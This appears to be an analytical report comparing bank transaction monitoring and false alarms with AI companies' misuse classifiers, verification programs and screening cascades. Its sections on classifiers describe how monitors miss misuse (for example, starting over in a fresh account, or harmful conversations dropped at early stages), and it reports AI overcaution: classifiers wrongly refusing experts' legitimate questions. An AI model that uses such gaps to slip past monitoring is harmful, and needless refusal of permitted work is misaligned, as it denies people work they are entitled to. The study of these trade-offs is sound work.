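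Monitoring a user's requests can make a false stated purpose harder to maintain, even if nobody has verified it. To stay convincing, a liar has to keep asking what an honest person in that role would ask, and give up requests that person would never make. This is little obstacle if the only request that matters is also normal for the role, or if the liar can start again in an account with no history. An honest user's purpose may also change, as when a student finishes a course and takes up a hobby, so a mismatch should prompt a question before it leads to a penalty.

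OpenAI has announced a version of this approach that depends on warning signs instead of a stated purpose. When recent chats suggest possible violence, ChatGPT will give more cautious answers about information that someone could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). It will also be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. More cautious answers are a suitable first response to weak evidence, because an innocent user loses some detail but keeps the account.

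Anthropic both verifies and monitors members of its security program. It generally requires them to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. Banks similarly keep monitoring customers who have passed an identity check.

### Who verification leaves out

Students, hobbyists and people without institutions have the least evidence to show. Anthropic's program accepts independent researchers, volunteer software maintainers and bug bounty hunters. Van de Meer got access after submitting a photo ID, a description of the work and public evidence that included a personal blog, and thought it right that such a barrier existed. But a student who is just starting may have no blog or completed work to show. Individuals also need a paid plan and can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are.

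Organizations can fail verification as well. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel it to share its access. The company is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An honest firm in a country where it could be forced to share its access may therefore have no evidence that would help its application.

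Signalling makes this worse because once most professionals can prove what they do, a person who only claims to be one starts to look suspicious. Some unverified people are impostors, but others are beginners, or professionals who don't want to hand over a passport. A classifier that treats a missing credential as a red flag would count it against all of them.

Defenders of verification can reply that the practical alternative is often to block everyone, and that excluded people can still use the ordinary models, which help with a good deal of security work. In biology, people without a suitable laboratory lose less when detailed help is withheld, because they can't safely carry out the most dangerous experiments anyway. This argument is weaker in computer security, where a hobbyist with a laptop can find a serious flaw.

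Institutions can vouch for some people who have no record of their own. Universities can apply to Anthropic's security program as organizations. Under a separate subscription plan for scientists, described in Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the head of a laboratory verifies their position and then adds other researchers. A similar arrangement could admit students to restricted services, with a teacher answering for them, but this would not help people outside universities. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for people who protect essential services, but a hobbyist's main problem is usually a lack of credentials rather than money.

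Verification also requires people to give up their anonymity. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer surveillance in exchange for access without the usual filters. Someone investigating a government's spyware could have good reasons to refuse, because the record would connect their name to the details of their work.

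Companies can reduce this burden without giving up the check. Anthropic already exempts some organizations from data retention, and its plan to let eligible customers store their own data would help others. For individuals, an outside body could examine the documents and tell the AI company only that the person qualifies. The company would need a way to have that body identify the person after serious misuse, or the credential would deter much less.

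## Alerts, thresholds and human review

Banks and AI companies detect far more odd behavior than their staff have time to examine, so each has to set thresholds above which a case gets a closer look. Lowering a threshold catches more misuse but also brings more innocent people under suspicion.

### From an alert to a filing decision

*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) is a case study of a bank that runs incoming transactions through 70 to 100 rules, called scenarios. Only a transaction that matches a scenario produces an alert, which then waits in a database. A café that triples its cash deposits would probably match a rule about sudden changes.

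A first reviewer clears alerts that have an obvious explanation. As FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* points out, an inheritance, a gift or the sale of a house can produce a payment unlike anything else in the account. If nothing obvious explains the café's cash, an investigator takes over and recommends whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR).

The recommendation typically goes to a final decision maker, who may be one person or a committee. FFIEC says banks should record the reason for each decision, including decisions not to file. It calls filing "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on the bank's process instead of individual decisions. If a bank followed its process and chose not to file, examiners should not criticize it unless the failure to file was significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

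A bank normally has 30 days to file a report, counted from when a review finds the activity suspicious, not from when the software produces the alert. An alert on its own therefore creates no duty to report anyone.

### Sixteen million alerts

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large US member banks, has the best public figures on how many alerts get through this process, with data for 2017.

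| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | About 16 million | |
| SARs filed | Over 640,000 | 4% of alerts |
| SARs that led to an inquiry from law enforcement | About 25,600 (estimated) | 4% of SARs |

An estimated 0.16% of alerts, or roughly 1 in 600, led to an inquiry. The banks employed more than 14,000 people on this and related work and spent about $2.4 billion. That comes to at most $150 per alert or $3,750 per suspicious activity report, since the money also paid for other duties, such as filing 5.2 million currency transaction reports.

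The funnel from alerts to SARs to inquiries is approximate. Several alerts about one customer can end in a single SAR, and some SARs start with a bank clerk's suspicion instead of an alert. The 4% inquiry rate is a median among the banks that keep such records, so applying it to all 640,000 SARs is a guess. The institute also represents banks, which want lighter reporting duties, and these figures support their case.

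Investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, so the absence of an inquiry does not mean that the customer was innocent or the report useless.

Banks that sorted their alerts by type said 18% concerned structuring, and 3,545 of the resulting suspicious activity reports led to inquiries. If 18% of all 16 million alerts concerned structuring, about 1 in 800 of those led to an inquiry. The true share would be higher if only some of the banks counted these inquiries.

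Banks and FinCEN disagree about how much work a SAR takes, but their figures measure different things. FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours per SAR, while a later survey by the Bank Policy Institute found an average of 21.41, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog. The institute divided all the hours worked by SAR-related staff by the number of SARs filed, so its figure includes time spent on alerts that did not lead to a SAR (Bank Policy Institute, 2024). If there were still 25 alerts for every SAR, as in 2017, 21.41 hours would allow about 51 minutes for each alert.

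### The "95% false positives" figure

People who work in anti-money-laundering often say that about 95% of alerts are false positives, but it is hard to find out who first measured this. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) gives 95–98% and credits a 2021 report by Lannoo and Parlour. Furst's guest post on a software vendor's blog, *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, gives 90–95% and credits the accounting firm PwC. The case study of one bank gives over 90% and cites a 2020 paper. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2022) says the share can exceed 98%, also citing someone else.

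In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, 4% of alerts became SARs. The other 96% or so were "false positives" only in the industry's sense of the term. A diagram of the usual process in PwC (2019) shows that an alert a reviewer finds not suspicious is "treated as a false positive", with no further work. The 96% figure measures how often bank staff close alerts. Some of the customers behind those alerts may have been laundering money, and some of the people in the other 4% had done nothing illicit.

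### Sampling on both sides of the line

A bank can check whether a threshold is in the right place by comparing cases just above it with cases just below it. Suppose a rule produces an alert when a business's monthly cash deposits are at least $20,000 more than it told the bank to expect. Investigators could review 200 businesses that exceeded their expected deposits by $20,000 to $22,000 and 200 that exceeded them by $18,000 to $20,000, using the same process for both groups.

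If, in an invented example, 10 businesses in the group just above the alert threshold deserve a suspicious activity report (SAR) and 9 in the group just below it do, the threshold barely distinguishes suspicious businesses from others, and the bank should consider lowering it. If neither group contains a suspicious business, the bank can consider raising it. The bank can't decide this from the average quality of the rule's alerts, because a small change in the threshold affects only businesses near it.

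Reviewing only the cases above the threshold is easier because staff already review them. But Sardine, a vendor of fraud software, explains in its glossary that this biases the test in the rule's favor, since it leaves out the cases the rule missed.

Small samples can also mislead. If investigators find nothing suspicious in 200 cases, the true share of suspicious cases could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. That may be too high for a bank that wants to miss very few of them.

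According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), U.S. Bank ran 22 monitoring rules and capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most. The bank also tested its alert thresholds by reviewing transactions that fell just below them. In November 2011, its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed this way over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012 and kept the caps.

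FinCEN found that the caps let the bank employ fewer people. The bank had only 30 investigators in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion, and one employee noted that the number of alerts they worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". Another rule blocked new alerts on any account that had produced one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious its activity had become. When the bank later reviewed a sample of past activity, mostly from six-month periods, it filed 1,528 late SARs on transactions it had missed because of these practices.

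In 2018, FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty for these and other violations. FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000, according to Banking Dive.

Banks can adjust their own alert thresholds, but the government sets the dollar amounts at which reporting becomes mandatory. The GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, cites a FinCEN analysis that found doubling both reporting thresholds in 2018 would have led banks to file 65% fewer currency transaction reports (CTRs) but only 21% fewer suspicious activity reports (SARs).

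### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Jensen and Iosifidis describe an AML system as estimating the probability that an activity deserves a report, then raising an alarm if that probability reaches a threshold. Where the threshold should be depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed case.

Let *p* be the probability that a case is misuse, *C* the cost of acting against an innocent person, and *H* the harm from missing real misuse. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, because it is a mistake only if the person is innocent. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Acting is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

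**act when p > C / (C + H)**

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the alert threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. If a miss is a million times as bad, the threshold falls to about one in a million.

The rule shows how badly U.S. Bank had set its threshold. If half the cases just below a threshold deserve a SAR, leaving them unreviewed makes sense only if reviewing an innocent customer is as bad as missing a suspicious one. Hardly anyone would say that losing an hour of an investigator's time is that bad.

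The threshold should also depend on what the company plans to do. In this invented example, the harm from a miss is always 10,000.

| Action | Cost if the person is innocent | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A second look by software | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Withholding one answer | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Banning the account | 100 | 1% |
| Reporting the user to the police | 2,500 | 20% |

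An AI company could therefore have enough evidence to withhold an answer but not enough to ban the person who asked for it.

The formula assumes that acting prevents all the harm. If a refusal prevents only a tenth of it because the user can easily find the answer elsewhere, only a tenth of *H* should count. With *C* at 1 and *H* at 100, the threshold rises from about 1% to about 9%. This is one reason to share facts more readily when any library has them.

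The rule is hard to use when the possible harm is very large, because the threshold for acting becomes very low. In the service imagined earlier, where 1 user in 10,000 has an illicit purpose, a threshold of one in a million would mean acting against everyone before any red flag appeared. That may be reasonable for a narrow subject, such as how to make a virus more dangerous, where few innocent people lose much by a refusal, but it would be absurd for chemistry as a whole. People also can't reliably tell a probability of one in a million from one in 100,000, although that difference might determine whether acting is justified.

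People also disagree about whose losses to count. A bank can face a large penalty for missing a launderer, while the customer bears much of the harm from a false alarm. A bank that considered only its own losses might flag too many people. U.S. Bank, however, had an incentive to flag too few, because every alert it suppressed saved work and it expected to hide its caps on alerts from its regulator.

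### Letting a model sort the alerts

Banks increasingly use machine learning to decide which alerts deserve attention. The bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* started a project in 2018 because it had too many false positives. It was testing a system in which rules still produced the alerts, and a model gave each alert from certain simpler rules a score from 1 to 100. The bank automatically closed the lowest-scoring alerts, and a dedicated team checked those closures. Staff used the scores to put the most worrying cases first.

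Using a model only to review the alerts that rules generate is cautious, because the model can save time on those alerts but can't find anything the rules missed.

*Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of research on compliance technology, reports that a model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB reduced manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. Suppose a bank using such a model has 2,500 alerts, of which 100 are suspicious, the same 4% as in the American survey. Staff would review 1,225 alerts and find 80 suspicious cases. The other 20 would be among the 1,275 alerts they skipped, or about 1.6% of them. Reviewing those alerts too would mean about 63 wasted reviews for each suspicious case found, so the bank should do it if missing a case is more than about 63 times as bad as wasting a review.

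*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) tested a model against simple rules on about 1.43 million synthetic transactions, 1,697 of which were laundering.

| Method | Alerts | Laundering transactions found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | About 150,000 | 525 | 0.35% | 31% |
| Machine-learning model | 72 | 64 | 89% | 4% |

The model does far better than the rules on false positives, but it missed 96% of the laundering. The rules produced about 325 extra alerts for each extra laundering transaction they found, so they would be the better choice if a miss were more than about 325 times as bad as a false alarm. The bank could also lower the model's threshold to find more laundering, probably with far fewer extra alerts per laundering transaction found than the rules produced.

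A claim that a model "cuts false positives" means little without the number of cases the model misses. Jensen and Iosifidis found few studies on flagging suspicious behavior, and these were hard to compare, partly because many researchers don't disclose what information their models use. They found some evidence that models trained on labeled cases do better than models that only detect outliers.

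Banks also worry about whether regulators will accept new methods. In October 2022, a Dutch appeals tribunal ruled largely in favor of the online bank bunq in a dispute with the Dutch central bank over bunq's data-driven customer checks. The case concerned how much freedom the law gives a bank to choose its methods, and the ruling did not establish that bunq's software was more accurate than ordinary rules.

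According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of 12 global banks, argues that banks should be willing to stop detecting some kinds of cases they reported in the past. The group believes a bank that tries to build a model to reproduce every old SAR will probably end up with an ineffective system. This fits the cost rule, as long as the cases the bank gives up are the less harmful ones.

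### Screening conversations in stages

Reviewing every conversation with a powerful language model would be slow and expensive. An AI company could use a cheaper arrangement called a cascade, in which a simple check screens all conversations and passes the doubtful ones to more careful checks. People review only the conversations that remain after those checks.

The screen that needs the least computation is a probe. While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned from examples and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the second version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, calculates that a probe on all 46 layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations for each token, or fragment of a word, compared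 with roughly 54 billion for the model itself. In tests on a fixed set of attacks that sought dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information, probes resisted the attacks about as well as separate classifiers that needed much more computation.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies a two-stage cascade, a probe followed by a language model with written instructions. Two thresholds on the probe's score set an uncertain range, and conversations that score within it go to the language model. The probe alone can classify those that score above or below it. Widening the range sends more conversations to the language model and costs more.

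Extra checks don't always help. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compared a wider and a narrower doubtful zone in a similar system. On four of its datasets, the F1 score differed between the two by only a few thousandths. On a dataset of toxic language, the wider zone covered scores from 0 to 0.30, which sent most messages to the slowest stage. The delay rose from 59 to 75 milliseconds.

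An invented example shows what a longer cascade does to a million conversations, 100 of them harmful.

| Stage | Harmful conversations remaining | Innocent conversations remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 |
| Cheap screen: keeps 98% of harmful ones and 5% of innocent ones | 98 | 49,995 |
| Stronger classifier: keeps 95% and 2% | 93 | 1,000 |
| Language-model review: keeps 95% and 10% | 88 | 100 |

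Human reviewers would read 188 conversations instead of a million, and almost half of those 188 would be harmful. But the system would filter out 12 harmful conversations before any person saw them, and later stages can't recover what earlier ones have dropped. The first stage should therefore have a low threshold. The cost rule also supports a low threshold, because passing an innocent conversation to another piece of software does very little harm.

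The example's assumptions about the later stages are optimistic, because if the first screen wrongly flags an innocent conversation, such as a novelist's questions about poison, the next stage may well flag it too.

At the surveyed banks, software produced 16 million alerts and people did most of the sorting, whereas in a cascade like this one, software does nearly all of it. This gives human reviewers time to read each case properly, but they see very little of what the software dismissed.

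### How often misuse classifiers are wrong

Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on examples generated from a written list of what is and is not allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that goes up to professional level, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, whose questions are difficult even for graduate students.

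A single false-positive rate for all users can hide a much higher rate for experts. A working chemist might be wrongly flagged every day, even if people asking for help with school chemistry rarely are. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, which suggests that the early version often flagged questions because it couldn't interpret them well enough.

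*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares its classifiers after setting each one to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. This makes the comparison fair, because any classifier can stop more attacks if it is allowed to refuse more conversations. But the researchers chose the 0.1% in advance, so it doesn't show how many innocent people a classifier would block on a service where users ask about different things.

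The false positive rates for AI companies (0.1%) and banks (95%) can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of all ordinary conversations and the second is a share of alerts. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a classifier that caught every harmful one and flagged 0.1% of the rest would produce about 1,000 false alerts for every 100 true ones. About 91% of its alerts would be false, which is close to the figure for banks.

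As models become more capable, the harm from a miss increases, so a classifier that was good enough for an older model may not be good enough for a newer one. The company then has to accept more false alarms, build a better classifier or hold the model back. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He said the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that the company believes more capable models require.

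The statement comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that also proposes laws for AI developers, so it is partly an argument for the company's approach. Still, delaying a product is expensive. U.S. Bank found that its monitoring was inadequate and carried on for years, whereas Anthropic says it stopped releasing new models when it reached a similar conclusion about its classifiers.

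### Learning which alerts were right

A bank that misses fraud on a stolen credit card usually finds out when the owner complains about the bill. Jensen and Iosifidis note that money laundering can go undetected for longer because it has no direct victim to complain, and that banks generally receive little feedback on the reports they file.

The Wolfsberg Group wants governments to tell banks what happened in closed investigations, so that banks can look for more of what proved useful. Consumer Finance Monitor points out that governments may not have the staff to collect this information and put it in a form that banks can use.

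Without feedback, banks judge alerts by whether their own staff file a SAR. Even U.S. Bank's 50% was the share of cases that were reported, with no evidence of how many involved a crime. If analysts file too readily on cash deposits near $10,000, a rule that flags such deposits will look productive. A model trained on the analysts' decisions will then give those deposits high scores, and the bank may take the agreement between model and staff as a sign that both are right.

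Closing alerts automatically can make this worse, because nobody may find out whether the model was wrong about them. The bank with the dedicated team has a partial remedy. It would be better to mix some low-scoring alerts at random into investigators' ordinary work without revealing the scores, much as the Dutch property study hid the flag counts from its criminologists. Investigators could still be wrong, but the model's scores would not influence their decisions.

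Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study of 335 suppliers of a company on trial for money laundering. Investigators had identified 23 of them as colluders, and the rest were unlabelled. The researchers treated the unlabelled suppliers as innocent when training their models, but expected the models to flag any hidden colluders among them. Apparent false positives could therefore be leads for investigators.

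AI companies have a similar problem. If a classifier blocks an answer, an innocent user may give up or rephrase the question, and a malicious one may try another service. In either case, the company seldom learns what the person wanted. After a ban, it can no longer see what the user does. Some banned users appeal, but many innocent people won't bother, and guilty ones can appeal too. The company may discover misuse it missed only when an investigator traces an attack or a set of fake posts back to its service.

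AI companies have one advantage in that they can safely stage attacks on their own systems. Anthropic had people spend thousands of hours trying to defeat its constitutional classifiers. Because the company knows the testers' aims, it can count how many attempts succeed. This measures how well the classifiers withstand the testers' methods, but it can't show how many real users are trying to cause harm or what methods they use.

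To find out how many harmful conversations the classifiers miss, reviewers would have to sample conversations that weren't flagged, as U.S. Bank's staff did with transactions below the alert threshold. This would intrude on the privacy of people who are almost all innocent, and rare harms would require a large sample. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million unflagged conversations is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 3 million and find no harmful ones. They might also fail to recognize a harmful conversation if the user had split the task among several accounts.

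## What false alarms cost innocent people

Most false alarms at a bank take up some of an analyst's time, and the customer never hears about them. Customers suffer when somebody acts on a pattern without finding out what caused it. The best-documented American example involves structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to evade a reporting requirement. It is well documented because an official auditor later reviewed the case files.

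### Seizures for structuring

Investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used to seize bank accounts that showed signs of structuring. They often did so through civil forfeiture, a legal action against property that doesn't require charging the owner with a crime. A judge had to find probable cause before issuing a warrant, but the owner usually learned of the case only after the money had been seized.

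The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, took a random sample of these investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) could classify 278 of them. In 252, or 91%, the auditors found no evidence that the money came from crime or was involved in any illegal activity besides the alleged structuring. The IRS established tax violations in 21 of these cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million. Most of the owners ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants, shops and gas stations.

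The agents had relied mainly on deposit records. Among 235 sets of documents supporting the seizures, 89% listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and 86% listed transactions on consecutive days. Only 3% showed that agents had interviewed the owner before the seizure and used the answers to establish probable cause. In 29% of the sets, the owner had also made cash transactions above $10,000, which is evidence against an intent to avoid reports.

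When agents did ask, it was usually too late to affect the seizure. Of the 229 interviews TIGTA examined, 210 took place after the seizure. In 54 cases, the owner gave a reasonable explanation, such as an insurance policy that restricted cash, but TIGTA found evidence that agents had considered or checked the explanation in only 11 of them. IRS officials said they often seized the money first so that nobody could move it.

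Many of these people had probably committed the offense of structuring, so 91% is not the share who were innocent. In 141 of the 229 interviews, the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted deliberately staying under $10,000. Structuring is illegal even with honestly earned money, as the IRS pointed out in its reply to the auditors. TIGTA answered that the seizure program was supposed to disrupt criminal enterprises but had mostly taken money from people with no other sign of crime.

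The agencies also had a financial reason to continue. Forfeited money went into a Treasury fund, and police forces and other agencies that had helped could request a share. By September 2015, the government had approved $25.3 million for other agencies out of the $57.5 million forfeited in structuring cases from fiscal 2012 to 2015.

### A restaurant in Iowa

Carole Hinders ran Mrs. Lady's, a Mexican restaurant in northwest Iowa that didn't take cards. In *Forfeiture Target Calls it 'a Violation of Civil Rights'* (2014), Finney reported that two IRS agents came to her home in May 2013 and told her they had seized the restaurant's checking account, which held $32,820.56. Her lawyers date the visit to August.

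Those lawyers worked for the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm that campaigns against civil forfeiture. According to the firm's *Iowa Forfeiture*, Hinders went to the bank often because she had been robbed before and didn't want cash to build up in the restaurant. She kept deposits below $10,000 because her mother, who used to do the bookkeeping, had told her that larger ones meant extra paperwork for the bank. She had done this for more than 30 years and had never heard of structuring.

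Her explanation shows how hard it is to judge intent, even in person. Someone who avoids a form to save the teller trouble is still avoiding the form, and a strict prosecutor might call that evasion. But nobody alleged that the money came from crime, and prosecutors never charged her.

The seizure left Hinders unable to pay the restaurant's bills. She borrowed from relatives, used credit cards and asked suppliers for credit. Lawyers warned her that fighting the case might cost as much as she hoped to recover. In December 2014, after taking her sworn testimony, the government asked the court to dismiss its own case, according to Danielson's *Government drops seizure case against northwest Iowa woman* (2014). She got the money back, but a federal appeals court ruled against her when she sought legal costs and interest.

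Without free lawyers, most people in her position would have had good reason to settle. Among the 252 lawful-source cases in TIGTA's sample, only one owner pursued the case to a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

### How the rules changed

In October 2014, the IRS said it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. TIGTA counted 171 investigations with civil structuring seizures in fiscal 2014, down from 241 in 2012, and 22 in fiscal 2015. The Justice Department adopted a similar policy in March 2015.

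The IRS then wrote to people who had already lost money and invited them to petition for its return. It decided some petitions itself and sent the Justice Department those from cases that had gone through the courts. The Institute for Justice's *Trump Signs Bill to Protect Small-Business Owners from IRS Seizures* (2019) reports the IRS's results, and *Testimony of John P. Cronan* (2018), by the acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, reports the department's results.

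| Who decided | Petitions | Granted | Money returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS | 208 | About 84% | Over $9.9 million |
| Justice Department | 256 | 16% | $1.9 million |

The cases that went to court may have been worse, but that can't explain the whole gap. The IRS had recommended granting 194 (76%) of the 256 petitions it sent to the Justice Department, which granted 41. Cronan explained that the department's rules required it to presume that a forfeiture was valid and not to reconsider the evidence. The petitioner was in effect asking for a pardon. Cronan also said that some of the unsuccessful petitioners had criminal convictions, had committed other crimes or had continued structuring after the seizure. The department declined to return $22.2 million.

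Congress wrote the narrower policy into law in July 2019. Under the U.S. Code's *Money and Finance* title, the IRS can use civil forfeiture for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another crime. The IRS must make a good-faith effort to find the owners and notify them within 30 days. If an owner requests a hearing in time, the IRS must return the money unless a court finds probable cause, normally within another 30 days.

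The law requires evidence of something beyond the deposit pattern before the IRS can seize the money, and if the government does nothing after an owner asks for a hearing, the owner gets the money back. Structuring is still illegal, and the law's limits on civil seizures apply only to the IRS.

### Closed accounts and whole groups of customers

A bank can close an account without a warrant. It can also drop an entire kind of customer as too much trouble, a practice called de-risking. Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*, a law firm's summary of a 2023 government study, describes it as indiscriminately ending or restricting business with broad categories of customers instead of assessing each one's risk. The study found that de-risking most affected smaller money transmitters, nonprofits working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that send few payments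 through American ones.

De-risking can affect even people who have never had trouble with their own bank. If a bank drops the small company a migrant uses to send money home, the migrant has to find another way. In a statement on the study, the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2023) said de-risking prevents humanitarian aid and disaster relief from arriving and can damage the economies of strategically important regions. It may also weaken monitoring, because people who lose access to banks may turn to channels where nobody files reports.

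The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Department Announces 2023 De-Risking Strategy* found that profitability was the primary factor in banks' decisions to reject groups of customers, and that the cost of anti-money-laundering compliance affected profitability. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* puts more weight on the government's role. It argues that banks often reject these groups because they fear that examiners will criticize them with hindsight if something goes wrong, and adds that no one has faced enforcement for filing too many suspicious activity reports. The two explanations are compatible, because a bank that fears criticism from examiners will spend more on checking a charity and so earn less from it.

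In June 2026, Berry reported in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* that more than 20,000 consumers had abruptly lost bank accounts in recent months. In the experts' opinion, banks were responding to the Trump administration's immigration policies. The count doesn't show how many of these customers had done anything suspicious.

### The campaign against "debanking"

The same administration has also campaigned against account closures. In August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "debanking", which means denying people banking services because of their political or religious views or their lawful business. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, then examined the nine largest.

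The OCC (2025) reported that between 2020 and 2023 these banks had restricted services to industries such as Arctic oil drilling, firearms, private prisons, tobacco and adult entertainment. Banks imposed many of the restrictions because of how the relationship might look to the public. One bank restricted activities that were legal but "contrary to [the bank's] values". Digital assets were the only category for which banks often cited financial crime. The OCC also counted a requirement for extra approval as a restriction, so a restricted customer had not necessarily lost an account.

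In October 2026, the OCC announced its final findings, reproduced in *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). After reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents, it concluded that all nine of the largest national banks had policies that "may have led" to customers losing access or having it limited. Comptroller Jonathan Gould went further, calling the report "irrefutable evidence" that the largest banks had discriminated against customers. The announcement doesn't give the number of customers who lost accounts, which would be the most useful figure for judging the harm. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also took action against the banks, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026).

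Under a rule that took effect on June 9, 2026, regulators no longer use reputation as a reason to criticize a bank, according to Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026). This may help a gun shop or a coal company, but it will probably do less for a charity that works in Syria, because the charity's bank can still cite the risk of financial crime and the cost of checking for it.

Customers often don't know why a bank closed their account. Regulators let banks explain a closure, provided the banks keep any suspicious activity report secret. Pratt argued in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* (2026) that regulators should require these explanations. An explanation would let an innocent customer correct a mistake, but it would also show a launderer what to hide next time.

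### When the flag is where someone comes from

Some red flags apply to particular groups by design. FFIEC's examples of possible terrorist financing include money from a business whose owners share the same origin, or from one that involves people of the same origin from higher-risk countries.

Taken literally, the first part would cover most family businesses, including the restaurant that Carole Hinders started with her mother. Analysts would hardly notice it there, and are more likely to apply it to people they regard as foreign.

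The flag also can't distinguish between members of the group it singles out. Suppose a city has 1,000 businesses run by people from one higher-risk country, and one of those businesses finances terrorism. The flag fires on all 1,000, so its likelihood ratio within that group is 1, and it doesn't help investigators identify the one financing terrorism. The 999 innocent owners still face more questions and delays than their competitors.

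Other flags can then appear for the same reason. A grocer who came from that country may send money to relatives there and import goods from it. If neighbors ask the grocer to forward money to their families too, the account will collect many small sums and send them to a few foreign recipients, which is another of FFIEC's examples. An analyst could count three or four flags that all follow from the innocent fact that the grocer knows people in the country.

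A similar problem arose in the detection of benefits fraud in the Netherlands, where the tax administration used nationality as one of the indicators in software that selected childcare benefit applications for closer checks. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and fined the administration €2.75 million in 2021. Officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the wider scandal in January of that year. Banks work under different rules, but the case shows that software can apply a crude assumption about origin to every applicant before anyone examines the results.

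### Wrongful blocks and bans in technology

Losing an account can do serious damage, even though AI companies can't seize a customer's savings. The *New York Times* described an early example in 2022. A father in San Francisco had photographed his young son's swollen genitals at a nurse's request, so that a doctor could see the pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the pictures as possible child abuse, and Google closed his account and reported him. He lost his email, contacts, family photographs and phone number. The police investigated and found no crime had occurred, but Google still refused to restore the account.

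The photograph did show a naked child, so better image recognition would not have prevented this mistake. Preventing it required knowing why the father took the picture, which he could have explained in a minute. The IRS made much the same mistake with deposit records, which listed the amounts accurately but didn't show why the owner had chosen them.

Scientists and security researchers face refusals more often than bans. After a classifier interrupted his harmless session, Sebastian van de Meer got wider access through Anthropic's verification program, but a beginner with less work to show might still be waiting.

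False alarms also add up faster for professionals. If a chemist asked 20 very difficult questions a day, an early version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers would wrongly block about five of them, based on its measured error rates. If a student asked 20 ordinary questions a day, it would wrongly block about two a week.

This matters most when a company counts past flags. Anthropic, for example, can make its detectors more sensitive for repeat offenders, although it doesn't treat a block alone as a violation. If a company did treat false alarms as violations, the chemist's first five would make a sixth more likely, and the chemist's account would soon look far worse than the student's.

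Researchers measure needless refusals with harmless questions that sound dangerous. *XSTest*, published by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues in 2023, has 250 such questions, including how to kill a computer process. Llama 2, an open model of that time, refused 38% outright. These tests identify models that react to an alarming word, but they are less useful for measuring the harm to a virologist, whose questions may closely resemble those of someone planning an attack.

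False alarms can also fall more often on some people because of how they write. Sap, Card and colleagues found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. The bias came partly from the people who had labeled the training examples. Liang and colleagues found in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) that software for detecting AI-written text wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers, but very few by American schoolchildren.

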